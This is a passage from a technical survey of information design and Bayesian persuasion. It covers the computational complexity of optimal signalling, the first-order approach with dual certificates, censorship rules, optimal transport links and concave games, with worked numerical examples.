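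The designer's best equilibrium is usually much harder to find than an arbitrary one. Averaging no longer helps, because the oracle must find the profile that maximizes the designer's payoff plus the deviation terms. *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011) calls this sum "deviation-adjusted social welfare" when the designer's payoff is the players' total payoff, and shows that the best equilibrium is easy to compute whenever the sum is easy to maximize.

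Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give fast methods for finding the best correlated equilibrium in anonymous games, where players care only about how many others choose each action, and in graphical games whose network is close to a tree. The problem is NP-hard in every other class they consider, so a fast method for any of those classes would also make it possible to quickly solve thousands of well-known problems that have no known fast method, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

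The difficulty can arise in the investment game. Suppose that each firm loses something for every rival that also invests, and that the government wants as many firms as possible to invest. For some multipliers, the oracle's problem in the bad state is then to find the largest group of firms in which no two are rivals, which is NP-hard. If firms instead gain when their partners invest, the oracle's problem can be solved quickly.

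### One receiver with many actions

The program can also be huge with a single receiver, because the number of states can be exponential in the number of actions. In the financial adviser example, two stocks with three possible types each gave nine states. Twenty stocks give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Each state has its own prior constraint, so the dual has about 3.5 billion prices, and the oracle alone does not help.

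Dughmi and Xu show that the difficulty depends on how the payoffs of different actions are related. When all n actions draw their types independently from the same list of m types, with known probabilities q_j, one can compute and carry out an exactly optimal rule in time polynomial in n and m. Some optimal rule treats all actions alike, so only two probabilities matter for each type j. Let x_j be the probability that the designer recommends a particular action and its type is j, and let y_j be the probability that the designer recommends that action and a particular other action has type j. The designer's payoff and the obedience constraint are both linear in these 2m numbers.

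It remains to determine which x_j are possible. Dughmi and Xu treat the actions as bidders in an auction and the recommendation as the prize. A theorem that Kim Border proved in 1991 then applies. For any set T of types, the probability that the winner's type is in T cannot exceed the probability that at least one bidder has such a type:

n Σ_{j in T} x_j ≤ 1 − (1 − Σ_{j in T} q_j)ⁿ.

Border's theorem states that these inequalities are also sufficient. With two stocks and T containing only type M, the right-hand side is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, which is the adviser's best payoff found earlier. There are exponentially many sets T, but a fast separation oracle exists for these inequalities, so the ellipsoid method applies again.

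Dughmi and Xu also give a simpler rule that labels each action "high" or "low" without looking at the others. If payoffs are never negative, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best payoff. In the example with two stocks, the adviser could label M stocks high, L stocks low, and H stocks high half the time. At least one stock is labeled high with probability 3/4, and a stock labeled high is an M with probability 2/3, so the adviser's expected payoff is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.5, or 90% of the best payoff.

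If the actions' types are independent but come from different distributions, computing the designer's best payoff is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, which researchers believe is harder than finding one. The proof rules out anything like Border's theorem for this case, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. There could still be a fast procedure that makes the right recommendation in each state without computing the overall payoff, but Dughmi and Xu leave that question open.

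In the most general case, payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and can be correlated in any way, and the designer can learn about the prior only by drawing sample states from it. For any ε > 0, there is a rule that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/ε, gives the designer a payoff within ε of the best obedient rule's, and never lets the receiver gain more than ε by disobeying. After seeing the true state, the designer draws more states from the prior and hides the true one at a random position among them. The designer then solves a linear program for this sample, with the obedience constraints relaxed by ε, and makes the recommendation that the solution gives for the true state. The receiver cannot tell the true state from the others in the sample, so a rule that is nearly obedient for the sample is nearly obedient for the prior.

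The sample size does not depend on the number of states, but it can still be very large. Dughmi and Xu prove that 256n²/ε⁴ × log(4n/ε) sampled states are enough for n actions, which is about 45 million when n = 2 and ε = 0.1. A smaller sample may be enough in practice.

No method can avoid both losses. Dughmi and Xu prove that, with any fixed limit on the number of samples it draws, a rule that is always exactly obedient cannot guarantee a payoff within any constant below 1 of the best. A rule that is always exactly optimal cannot keep the receiver's loss from obeying below any constant under ¼. The investment example shows why exact obedience is fragile. If the government believes that half of all projects are good, but the true share is 49%, its usual rule raises the firm's belief only to 0.636, below the threshold of 0.645, so the firm never invests. Yet the firm would lose only about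 0.014 per recommendation by obeying. The positive result assumes that the receiver ignores a loss of this size.

### Advice from separate sources

The labelling rule also works if each stock has its own adviser who knows nothing about the other stock. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a receiver who cares about the sum of the parts and does not choose among them, such as a buyer who needs the total weight of a system's components to stay within a limit. Suppose each of two parts is worth 1 or −2 with equal probability, and the buyer accepts if the expected total is at least 0. A designer who sees both parts can get the buyer to accept with probability 3/4 by pooling all the cases except the one in which both parts are bad. If each source sees only its own part, the highest probability they can achieve is 3/5.

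If the parts are independent and the best joint rule leads to acceptance with probability V, separate sources can achieve an acceptance probability of at least V²/36. This bound does not shrink as the number of parts grows, but it is of little use for two parts, since at V = 3/4 it guarantees only 0.016. When the prior is an explicit list of probabilities, a polynomial-time algorithm can find rules with this guarantee. If the parts are correlated, separate sources may achieve an acceptance probability near zero even when V = 1/2.

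Jia and colleagues also describe a 2025 result by Niloufar Mirzavand Boroujeni, Krishnamurthy Iyer and William Cooper, in which a receiver decides whether to join one of n independent service locations. Signalling separately about each location achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the best payoff, the same guarantee as the labelling rule.

*Algorithmic Information Design for Searchers with Uncertain Alternatives* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who sees an advertisement and can then pay to inspect the product before choosing between it and a private alternative. The program chooses the joint probabilities of the product's value and an index, which is the value of the alternative at which the buyer is just willing to pay for an inspection. Both quantities are continuous, so the program has infinitely many variables and constraints. Du and colleagues round both quantities to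 grids and get within any ε of the seller's best payoff in time polynomial in 1/ε.

### Many receivers with private recommendations

In *Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016), Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko remove one source of difficulty by assuming that each receiver either acts or does not, and cares only about their own action and the state. The designer's payoff f(S) depends on the set S of receivers who act, and may also depend on the state. It never falls when a receiver is added to S.

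Since receivers do not affect one another, the oracle must maximize f(S) plus a separate weight for each member of S. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) proves that, for any class of such functions, the best private rule can be computed in polynomial time if and only if this maximization can. The maximization is easy when f depends only on the number of receivers who act, as in the example with 30 firms, or when f is supermodular, which means that an additional receiver is worth more to the designer when more others act.

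Babichenko and Barman (2016), in *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, make the solution easier to see when there are two states. Each receiver has a persuasion level, the highest probability with which the designer can get that receiver to act in the bad state (0.55 for each firm in the example). Given these levels, the designer only has to choose how to correlate the receivers' actions in the bad state. If f is supermodular, the designer draws one random number between 0 and 1 and persuades every receiver whose level exceeds it, so that the receivers act together as often as possible.

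If f is submodular, meaning that each additional receiver is worth less when more others act, the designer has the opposite aim. Babichenko and Barman prove that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best payoff is then NP-hard, and they give a fast method that achieves this share. Dughmi and Xu show that when there are two states, the designer can also achieve it by persuading each receiver as often as possible, independently of the others. This rule does not depend on f.

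In an example by Dughmi and Xu, the state is good with probability 1/(n + 1), and each of n receivers gains 1 from acting in the good state and loses 1 from acting in the bad one. The designer wants at least one receiver to act. With 30 receivers, the best private rule always succeeds, because in the bad state it persuades exactly one receiver, chosen at random. Drawing recommendations independently for each receiver succeeds with probability 0.65, and the best public signal succeeds with probability 2/31, or about 0.065.

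The simple rule fails when there are many states, because the designer must then choose the bad states in which to use up each receiver's willingness to obey. With m states, no rule that ignores f can guarantee more than about 1/√m of the best payoff. Dughmi and Xu give a different method for this case that again achieves 1 − 1/e of the best payoff, less an arbitrarily small ε.

Two extensions use the same oracle or a similar one. *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design* (2022) lets receivers have private types and report them, and shows that the designer can still compute the best rule quickly if the designer's payoff is supermodular or depends only on how many receivers act. Dughmi and colleagues let receivers benefit from one another's actions, as the two firms do at ε = 0.1, and reduce the design problem to maximizing set functions of the same kind as the designer's and the receivers'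 payoffs.

### Public signals

An optimal public signal is harder to compute than a private one, even though it gives every receiver the same belief. With 30 receivers, a private rule needs only one obedience constraint per receiver for the recommendation to act. A public rule needs a separate set for every announcement, about 16 billion constraints in all, because each receiver hears what the others are told. The number of variables and the number of constraints then both grow exponentially with the number of receivers.

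Dughmi and Xu prove that it is NP-hard to guarantee any constant share of the best payoff with public signals, even when the designer only wants as many receivers as possible to act. With private signals, that objective splits into a separate problem for each receiver. Their proof uses a network in which each node is both a receiver and one of the equally likely states. Receiver i gains ½ from acting if the state is i, loses 1 if the state is a neighbour of i, and loses a tiny amount otherwise. Two neighbours i and j never both act on the same belief, because i would need state i to be at least twice as likely as state j, and j would need the reverse. Every public signal therefore persuades a group with no links between its members, and even approximating the size of the largest such group is NP-hard. The construction uses as many states as receivers. With two states, the problem is easy,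 because the only beliefs that matter are 0, 1 and the receivers' thresholds.

Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, find similar obstacles when players affect one another. They consider a designer who uses public signals to help one player in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always get within ε of that player's best payoff in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game. The proof shows that the separation problem for the dual is hard and that this makes the design problem hard too. Even an algorithm that takes polynomial time for each fixed ε is impossible if, as is commonly conjectured, it is hard to find a hidden cluster of mutually linked nodes in a random network.

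Their second case concerns drivers who choose routes through a road network, where travel times rise linearly with traffic. The designer wants to minimize the average travel time. Full disclosure always keeps this average to at most 4/3 times the lowest that any public signal can achieve. Guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method has a better worst-case guarantee than full disclosure.

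### Receivers who see one another's messages

Many organizations lie between these two cases, because managers can read what their staff receive but not the reverse. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) studies such hierarchies with two states and two actions per receiver, where the hierarchy is a forest, meaning that nobody has more than one direct supervisor.

In one example, the states are equally likely and the designer needs at least two of three receivers to act. The first acts if the probability of the good state is at least 1/2, and the other two act if it is at least 2/3. With private messages, the designer always succeeds. The first receiver acts without persuasion, and in the bad state the designer encourages exactly one of the other two. If the first receiver supervises the others and sees their messages, conflicting messages reveal that the state is bad. The supervisor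 then does not act, so the designer succeeds only half the time. Sending everyone the same message raises the probability of success to 3/4.

The best plan achieves 5/6. In either state, the designer sends the subordinates conflicting messages two thirds of the time, so the conflict gives the supervisor no information about the state. The rest of the time, the designer encourages both subordinates in the good state and discourages both in the bad one. An encouraged subordinate believes the good state has probability exactly 2/3.

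Zabarnyi gives polynomial-time methods for any forest hierarchy when the designer's payoff depends only on how many receivers act, or is a sum of separate amounts for each receiver. When the payoff is supermodular, the problem is easy with private messages but NP-hard with a hierarchy, even one made up only of chains of three people. A simple method still guarantees a share of the best payoff, and that share depends on the depth of the hierarchy, not on the number of receivers. If some people have two supervisors who cannot see each other's messages, the problem is hard to approximate closely even when the payoff depends only on how many receivers act and the hierarchy has just two levels.

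## One receiver with a continuum of actions: the first-order approach

Every player so far has chosen from a short list, but many decisions are a matter of degree, such as how much to invest or what price to charge. If a firm can invest any whole percentage of its budget from 0 to 100, it has 101 actions, and the recommendation program has 101 × 100 = 10,100 obedience constraints. With a continuum of actions, there are infinitely many recommendations a, and each has a constraint for every other action a′.

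The first-order approach replaces all the constraints on a recommendation with one equation. Suppose that, whatever the receiver believes, the receiver's expected payoff rises up to some action and falls after it. The receiver is then at the peak exactly where the slope is zero, so the receiver obeys a recommendation a exactly when

E[∂u/∂a(a, ω) | a] = 0,

where the expectation uses the receiver's beliefs after hearing a. Bengt Holmström and James Mirrlees used a similar device to study how to pay workers whose effort the employer cannot see. Kolotilin, whose example of a school and an employer appeared earlier, brought it to persuasion in 2018.

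A payoff that is concave in the action in every state satisfies the condition, because an average of concave functions is concave. A payoff that only has a single peak in each state may fail it. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the receiver loses √|a − ω|. The expected loss is 0.5 at a = 0 or a = 1 and about 0.707 at a = ½. Its slope is zero at a = ½, but that is the receiver's worst choice between 0 and 1.

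### The program and its dual

The recommendation rule π is now a probability measure, which assigns probabilities to sets of actions and states because any single pair may have probability zero. The designer's program is to

maximize ∫ v(a, ω) dπ(a, ω)
subject to ∫_{C×Ω} ∂u/∂a(a, ω) dπ(a, ω) = 0 for every set C of actions,
π(A × B) = μ0(B) for every set B of states.

The dual has a state price γ(ω) for each state and a single multiplier λ(a) for each action:

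minimize ∫ γ(ω) dμ0(ω)
subject to γ(ω) ≥ v(a, ω) + λ(a) ∂u/∂a(a, ω) for every a and ω.

λ(a) can have either sign because it belongs to an equation. To see how it relates to the earlier multipliers, go back to a grid of actions a small step h apart. If neither neighbour of a is better than a, no other action is, so only the constraints against a + h and a − h matter. Moving up by h changes the receiver's payoff by about h ∂u/∂a, and moving down changes it by about −h ∂u/∂a. Together the two constraints therefore contribute

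h[λ(a − h|a) − λ(a + h|a)] ∂u/∂a

to the dual, and the factor in front of ∂u/∂a becomes λ(a). It is positive if the receiver is tempted to do less than the designer recommends, and negative if the receiver is tempted to do more.

As in the finite program, the expected state price is an upper bound on the designer's payoff, and an obedient rule attains it if the dual constraint holds with equality wherever the rule puts probability. Each recommended action then maximizes the right-hand side in its state, which requires

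∂v/∂a + λ(a) ∂²u/∂a² + λ′(a) ∂u/∂a = 0.

Averaging this over the states in which the designer recommends a eliminates the last term and gives

λ(a) = −E[∂v/∂a | a] / E[∂²u/∂a² | a].

So λ(a) is the designer's gain from a slight increase in the receiver's marginal payoff. The denominator determines how far the action moves, and the numerator is the value of that movement to the designer.

Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025), in *Persuasion and Matching*, prove that both programs have solutions and the same value. They assume smooth payoffs, a receiver whose expected payoff has a single peak and who wants higher actions in higher states, and a designer who always wants higher actions. They also point out that the 2018 proof was incomplete in showing that λ can be bounded. If the receiver's expected payoff has several peaks, the dual still gives a valid bound when payoffs are differentiable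 and recommended actions are interior, because the slope is zero at every interior peak. But the rule that attains the bound may recommend actions the receiver will not take.

### Three cases with a quadratic payoff

Let the receiver's payoff be −(a − ω)²/2. The marginal payoff is ω − a, so the receiver chooses the expected value of the state. Let the designer's payoff v(a) depend only on the action.

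The same program describes a choice between two actions. Suppose a firm has a private cost r, independent of ω, and invests if the expected value of a project is at least r. If a signal raises the expected value to a, the firm invests when r ≤ a. So if the government wants the firm to invest, v(a) is the probability that r ≤ a. Kolotilin proves this equivalence for a broad class of payoffs.

The dual constraint is now

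γ(ω) ≥ v(a) + λ(a)(ω − a).

For a fixed a, the right-hand side is a line in ω that passes through (a, v(a)) with slope λ(a). At a recommended action, the formula for λ gives λ(a) = v′(a), so the line is tangent to v at a.

Suppose v = a², which is the firm's probability of investing if high costs are more common than low ones. With λ(a) = 2a, the right-hand side of the dual constraint is a² + 2a(ω − a) = ω² − (a − ω)². This is at most ω², so the prices γ(ω) = ω² satisfy the constraint. Full disclosure yields ω² in state ω, so it attains the bound and is optimal. Equality holds only at a = ω, so no other rule is optimal.

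Suppose the designer's payoff is v = −a². Adding 2a gives 2a − a², the probability of investing when low costs are more common, and doesn't affect the choice of rule because the average action always equals the prior mean m. Let λ(a) = −2m for every a. The right-hand side of the dual constraint becomes m² − 2mω − (a − m)², which is never more than m² − 2mω, so m² − 2mω is a feasible price. Its expectation is −m², which the designer earns by revealing nothing, so revealing nothing is optimal.

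Here λ(a) equals v′(a) only at a = m. Setting λ(a) = −2a everywhere also gives a valid bound, but if the state is uniform on [0, 1], that bound is ¼, while the optimal value is −¼. The bound therefore depends on the multipliers even at actions the designer never recommends.

**v = 3a² − 2a³, with a uniform state on [0, 1].** This is the probability of investing when costs cluster around ½. The function is convex up to ½, which favours disclosure, and concave beyond it, which favours pooling. Suppose the designer reveals states below a cutoff c and pools the rest, so that the pooled mean is m = (1 + c)/2. Adding the state c to the pool earns v(m) there, but it also lowers the mean for all the other pooled states, at a cost of v′(m)(m − c). At the best cutoff, the designer is indifferent between adding c and revealing it:

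v(c) = v(m) − v′(m)(m − c).

The solution is c = ¼, with a pooled mean of 5/8. The certificate is

γ(ω) = v(ω) for ω ≤ ¼, and γ(ω) = (45/32)ω − 25/128 for ω ≥ ¼.

The straight part of γ is the tangent to v at 5/8. The tangent minus v is (ω − 5/8)²(2ω − ½), which is non-negative from ¼ upwards, so γ is never below v. It is also convex, because its slope jumps up at ¼, from 1.125 to about 1.406. Setting λ(a) equal to v′(a) below ¼ and to 45/32 from ¼ upwards keeps every line in the dual constraint on or below γ. γ is straight over the pooled states, so its average there is its value at 5/8, which is v(5/8) ≈ 0.684. The bound therefore equals the sender's expected payoff under the rule.

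| Designer's payoff | Best rule | λ(a) | γ(ω) | Best value | Full disclosure | No disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² | Full disclosure | 2a | ω² | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| −a² | No disclosure | −1 | ¼ − ω | −0.25 | −0.333 | −0.25 |
| 3a² − 2a³ | Reveal below ¼, pool the rest | 6a − 6a², then 45/32 | v, then a tangent | 0.526 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The table assumes a uniform state on [0, 1] in all three cases.)

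In the third case, the state ω = 1 has a price of 1.21, although the designer earns 0.684 there. The difference of 0.527 is the state's pooling externality, which arises because high states raise the pooled mean. The designer also earns 0.684 in a state just above ¼, but the price of that state is only 0.156.

The concave closure of v over the possible means suggests a higher value for the third case. The line from 0 that touches v at ¾ has a height of 0.5625 at the prior mean of ½. Reaching that value would require a posterior mean of exactly 0 a third of the time. A posterior mean of 0 is possible only when the state is exactly 0, which has probability zero under a uniform prior. In general, a distribution of posterior means is feasible exactly when the prior is a mean-preserving spread of it, meaning that adding noise with conditional mean zero to the posterior mean gives the prior.

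### Censorship

Economists call the rule in the third case upper censorship. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022) show that some upper-censorship rule is optimal for every prior if and only if v′ never rises again once it has started to fall. If v is concave first and convex afterwards, the designer's best rule reveals high states and pools low ones. Kolotilin also gives exact conditions under which it is optimal to reveal a middle interval and pool the states on each side separately.

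A receiver with one known threshold is an extreme case, because v jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose the firm in the running example invests when the chance of success is at least 0.645, and this chance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across projects. The government should reveal every chance below 0.29 and pool the rest, whose average is 0.645. The firm then invests 71% of the time, compared with 35.5% under full disclosure.

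Simple cutoffs can be suboptimal if the state takes only a few values. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2025) study designers who are limited to monotone rules, which pool only neighbouring states. With v = 3a² − 2a³ and a state that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the only monotone rules are full disclosure and no disclosure, and each earns 0.5. A designer who can randomize pools state 1 with a third of the cases of state 0, which gives a pooled mean of ¾ and a payoff of 0.5625. That payoff was unattainable under a uniform prior.

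Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk also find that, with a continuous state, a designer whose payoff has two peaks may need to pool non-adjacent intervals of states. Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1] and the designer wants the posterior mean to be either 0.4 or 0.6. Splitting the interval at a cutoff doesn't work, because the means of the two parts always differ by ½. Each message must therefore mix low and high states.

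### Receivers who respond imperfectly

Upper censorship makes a receiver with a known threshold indifferent, so it relies on the receiver breaking the tie in the designer's favour. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) replaces this receiver with one who follows the logit quantal response model. This receiver acts with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where g is the expected gain from acting and β measures how sharply the receiver responds to it. An indifferent receiver therefore acts only half the time.

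The probability of acting is an S-shaped function of the gain, so censorship remains optimal for every β. A less rational receiver should get at least as much information as a more rational one. In the running investment example with β = 10, the test that is optimal for a rational firm passes 55% of bad projects and leads to investment 39% of the time, compared with 50% under full disclosure. The best test passes a quarter of bad projects, so a pass raises the firm's belief to 0.8, and the firm invests 57% of the time.

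A designer may not know β or may be unable to adapt to it, as when a platform shows every customer the same quality badge. Feng and colleagues prove that censorship is still optimal if the platform guards against the worst β, whether it judges a rule by its payoff, its regret or the share it gets of what it could have earned by knowing β. The best rule for this share guarantees at least 89.96%, while the rule designed for rational users guarantees only 50%. A platform can therefore keep a single badge but should award it to fewer products, and the extra information leaves users at least as well off, whatever their β.

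### Testing full disclosure and no disclosure

When v also depends on the state, or the receiver's payoff isn't quadratic, we can still test the two simplest rules without solving the whole program. Let a*(ω) be the receiver's best action when the state is known. If full disclosure is optimal, the price of each state is v(a*(ω), ω), and the dual constraint requires that for each a there is a number λ(a) with

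v(a*(ω), ω) − v(a, ω) ≥ λ(a) ∂u/∂a(a, ω) for every ω.

In states where the receiver would prefer an action higher than a, the marginal payoff is positive and the inequality sets an upper limit on λ(a). In states where the receiver would prefer a lower action, it sets a lower limit. A suitable λ(a) exists if no lower limit exceeds an upper limit, which we can check by comparing states two at a time. Multiplying out the denominators turns each comparison into the condition that the designer prefers revealing the two states to pooling them in the proportions that make the receiver choose a. Kolotilin proves that full disclosure is optimal if and only if this condition holds for every pair of states and every action in between.

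With the quadratic receiver, the test reduces to convexity of v when v depends only on the action. Now suppose instead that v(a, ω) = w(ω)a, so that the designer cares more about the action in some states than in others. If two states have probabilities ρ and 1 − ρ in the pool, the gain from revealing them is

ρ(1 − ρ)[w(ω_2) − w(ω_1)](ω_2 − ω_1).

Full disclosure is therefore optimal exactly when w never falls as the state rises.

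To test whether no disclosure is optimal, we need three states. We compare the designer's payoff from pooling all three at the action the receiver would take without information with the payoff from pooling two and revealing the third. Kolotilin shows that it is enough to consider third states arbitrarily close to the state in which the uninformed action is best. The other two states then have very small probabilities, so the test is whether the designer would gain by splitting off a rare signal.

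In the third worked case, the uninformed action is ½. Suppose we take the states 0 and 0.2 with probability 0.05 each and the state 0.544 with probability 0.9, so that the mean is still ½. Pooling the first two states and revealing the third gives an expected payoff of 0.513, compared with 0.5 from pooling all three. Disclosing nothing therefore cannot be optimal in this case.

### Pairing states

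Comparing states two at a time is enough to test whether full disclosure is optimal, because any rule can be split into signals that each come from at most two states. In the third worked case, the designer can split the pooled message into pairs of states equally far above and below 5/8. Each pair has a mean of 5/8, so the receiver's action doesn't change.

Kolotilin and colleagues prove that such a split is always possible under the first-order approach. The logic is the same as for basic solutions of a finite linear program. The beliefs that lead to a given action satisfy two equations, one requiring the probabilities to sum to one and the other requiring the receiver's expected marginal payoff to be zero. At the corners of this set of beliefs, at most two states have positive probability.

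The result can fail when the receiver's payoff has several peaks. In one example, the designer has three castles, one of which is undefended, and the attacker can attack two. If a signal narrows the undefended castle down to two, the attacker can attack both and win every time. If the designer reveals nothing, the attacker wins only two thirds of the time.

Kolotilin and colleagues also give a condition under which every optimal signal comes from at most two states. The condition fails when payoffs depend only on the expected state, as in the three worked cases, where the designer can pool many states at no loss. For almost all other designer payoffs, revealing nothing is suboptimal when the prior has three or more states, even if the designer and the receiver always disagree about whether the action should be higher or lower.

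The designer now has to choose which states to pair, and in what proportions. Suppose the designer pools a low and a high state at one action and reveals a state between them that leads to a higher action. The designer could move some of the extreme pair to the higher action and an equal amount of the middle state to the lower one, with the extremes mixed so that the mean state at each action stays the same. With a quadratic receiver, this swap raises the designer's payoff whenever ∂v/∂a is convex in the state, because a convex function is higher on average at the extremes than in the middle. Extreme pairs should then lead to higher actions than the states between them.

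If, in addition, the designer would rather pool any two states than reveal them, the optimal pairs are nested. The designer pools the lowest state with the highest, the next lowest with the next highest, and so on, and reveals only one state in the middle. Kolotilin and colleagues call this negative assortative disclosure and derive two differential equations that determine the pairs.

The supplement by Kolotilin and colleagues has an example that can be solved directly from the dual. The receiver is quadratic and v(a, ω) = a/ω, so the designer cares most about the action in low states. With λ(a) = a, the right-hand side of the dual constraint is a/ω + a(ω − a), which is highest at a = ½(ω + 1/ω), so the states ω and 1/ω lead to the same action. Suppose the logarithm of ω is uniform between −1 and 1. The designer then pools each ω with 1/ω in equal proportions, and the receiver's action is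 the average of the two. The most extreme pair, 0.37 and 2.72, leads to an action of 1.54, while ω = 1 is revealed and leads to an action of 1. The designer's expected payoff is 1.407, which equals the expected state price. Revealing nothing would give 1.381, and full disclosure would give 1.

Several earlier findings fit this pattern. In Goldstein and Leitner's model of bank stress tests, the regulator pools the strongest banks with the weakest banks it wants to help, and these two groups receive the most funding. In Friedman and Holden's model of gerrymandering, a party puts its most extreme supporters in the same districts as its most extreme opponents.

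### The link to optimal transport

Optimal transport studies how to match two distributions at the lowest cost or for the highest gain, as when a planner assigns workers to jobs. The standard problem fixes both distributions. In persuasion, the prior fixes the distribution of states, but the designer chooses the distribution of actions, subject to obedience. The persuasion dual therefore minimizes only the average of γ, whereas the standard transport dual has a price function for each distribution in its objective.

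A closer relative is martingale optimal transport, which researchers in finance use to bound option prices. It imposes the same mean condition as the quadratic receiver's problem but fixes both distributions, and its dual may have no solution. Kolotilin and colleagues suggest that their problem is easier because the sender can choose the distribution of actions.

Their theorems also apply outside persuasion, so they call the general problem optimal productive transport. For example, the state can be a worker's ability, a belief can be the mix of workers in a firm, and the action can be the effect that colleagues have on one another's output. The price of a state is then the competitive wage of a worker with that ability. The most able workers may earn more than their own output because they make their colleagues more productive.

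### Price functions

The certificate in the third worked case relied on γ being convex and never below v. When the designer's payoff depends only on the expected state, these two conditions are the constraints of a simpler dual, which minimizes the average of p under the prior over convex functions p that are never below v. The two duals have the same value. Given such a p, we can set γ = p, take the supporting line of p at any a, and lower it until it passes through (a, v(a)). Its slope serves as λ(a). Conversely, any γ that satisfies the original dual constraint is at least as high as every line through (a, v(a)) with slope λ(a), and the pointwise supremum of these lines is a convex function that is never below v.

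Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, interpret p as prices in a market. The designer is a consumer who owns the prior and uses it to buy beliefs for the receiver. A single firm can turn precise information into vaguer information. Prices must be convex. Otherwise, some mean would cost more than the states that mix to produce it, and the firm could profit without limit by mixing them. Under the optimal prices, the designer buys only means at which p equals v. In the third worked case, these are the means up to ¼ and the mean 5/8.

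If the designer's payoff depends on the whole belief, we can use the hyperplane dual from the earlier section on state prices, but with infinitely many states, optimal prices may not exist. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that an optimal rule exists, and that the designer's problem and its dual have the same value, if the designer's payoff v̂ is bounded and takes the higher value wherever it jumps. The second condition holds if the receiver breaks ties in the designer's favour.

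Optimal prices exist if and only if the value of the problem has bounded steepness at the prior, meaning that a small change in the prior cannot raise the value at an unlimited rate. This holds if v̂ is Lipschitz, meaning that its rate of change is bounded.

A contrived example shows how optimal prices can fail to exist. Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1], and the designer earns 1 if the receiver assigns probability 1/2 to each of the states 0 and 1, and nothing otherwise. No rule earns more than zero, since these two states have probability zero. Prices must be non-negative, and those of states 0 and 1 must add up to at least 2. A continuous price function with narrow spikes at both ends can have an average as close to zero as we like, but none has an average of exactly zero.

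The Lipschitz condition is sufficient but not necessary for optimal prices to exist. In the example with a threshold of 0.645 and a uniform chance of success, v jumps, but optimal prices exist. They are zero up to a chance of 0.29, then rise linearly to 2 at a chance of 1. Their average is 0.71, the probability that the firm invests.

### States with more than one dimension

Dworczak and Kolotilin extend convex prices to states that are vectors. An example of this kind appears in Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*. A product has two qualities, x_1 and x_2, uniformly distributed on the unit square, and the designer's payoff is the product of their expected values. This payoff can be written as

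x_1x_2 = ¼(x_1 + x_2)² − ¼(x_1 − x_2)².

The payoff is convex in the sum of the qualities, which favours disclosure, and concave in their difference, which favours pooling. The best rule reveals only the sum. After learning it, the receiver has the same expectation for both qualities. The price function ¼(x_1 + x_2)² is convex, is never below the payoff, and equals it when the two qualities are equal. The average price is 7/24, or about 0.292, which is also the average payoff under the rule. Full disclosure and no disclosure each give an average payoff of 0.25.

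Prices can verify that a candidate rule is optimal, and Wang narrows the search for candidates. Some optimal distribution of posterior means is always an extreme point, the counterpart of a corner in a finite program. With a one-dimensional continuous state, an extreme point has at most two posterior means in each interval that the designer pools. Dworczak and Kolotilin had asked whether d + 1 means are enough for a pooling region of dimension d. Wang proves that extreme points have at most d + 1 means in each such region if the prior puts no probability on the regions' boundaries. In the example, the regions are the infinitely many line segments along which the sum is constant. The bound allows two posterior means on each segment, but each has only one.

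## Concave games: proving an information structure optimal with a dual certificate

With one receiver, the first-order approach replaces many obedience constraints with a single equation, and it saves far more work when there are several players. If ten investors can each put any whole percentage of their funds into a project, there are more than 10²⁰ action profiles for each state. Smolin and Yamashita (2026), in *Information Design in Smooth Games*, avoid listing these profiles by letting actions form a continuum and restricting the shape of payoffs.

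In a concave game, each player i chooses a real number a_i. For every state and every profile of the others' actions, player i's payoff is continuously differentiable and concave in a_i and reaches its maximum at some finite action. The payoff need not be continuous in the state or the others' actions. Concavity may be weak, so the payoff can be linear in a_i over some range.

As with one receiver, concavity means that a player obeys the recommendation a_i exactly when the marginal payoff, averaged over the state and the others' recommendations, is zero:

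E[∂u_i/∂a_i(a, ω) | a_i] = 0.

(Taking the derivative inside the average requires a regularity condition, which holds, for example, when payoffs are polynomials.) The designer's program is to

maximize ∫ v(a, ω) dπ(a, ω)
subject to ∫_{C×A_−i×Ω} ∂u_i/∂a_i(a, ω) dπ = 0 for every player i and every set C of that player's actions,
π(A × B) = μ0(B) for every set B of states.

The dual has a price for each state and, for each player, one multiplier per recommended action:

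minimize ∫ γ(ω) dμ0(ω)
subject to γ(ω) ≥ v(a, ω) + Σ_i λ_i(a_i) ∂u_i/∂a_i(a, ω) for every a and ω.

Smolin and Yamashita put the sum on the other side of the inequality, so their multipliers have the opposite sign. With the sign used here, λ_i(a_i) is the designer's gain from a slight increase in player i's marginal payoff at a_i, as in the one-receiver case.

### A contract with an agent who controls everyone

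Fix the multipliers and write

w(a, ω) = v(a, ω) + Σ_i λ_i(a_i) ∂u_i/∂a_i(a, ω).

As in the finite program, the state price γ(ω) is the largest value of w(a, ω) that the imaginary agent who controls every player can reach in state ω. Smolin and Yamashita read the dual as a contracting problem between this agent and a principal:

1. The principal announces a contract, which consists of one function λ_i for each player.
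2. Chance settles the state, and the agent sees it.
3. The agent chooses the whole profile a and receives w(a, ω).

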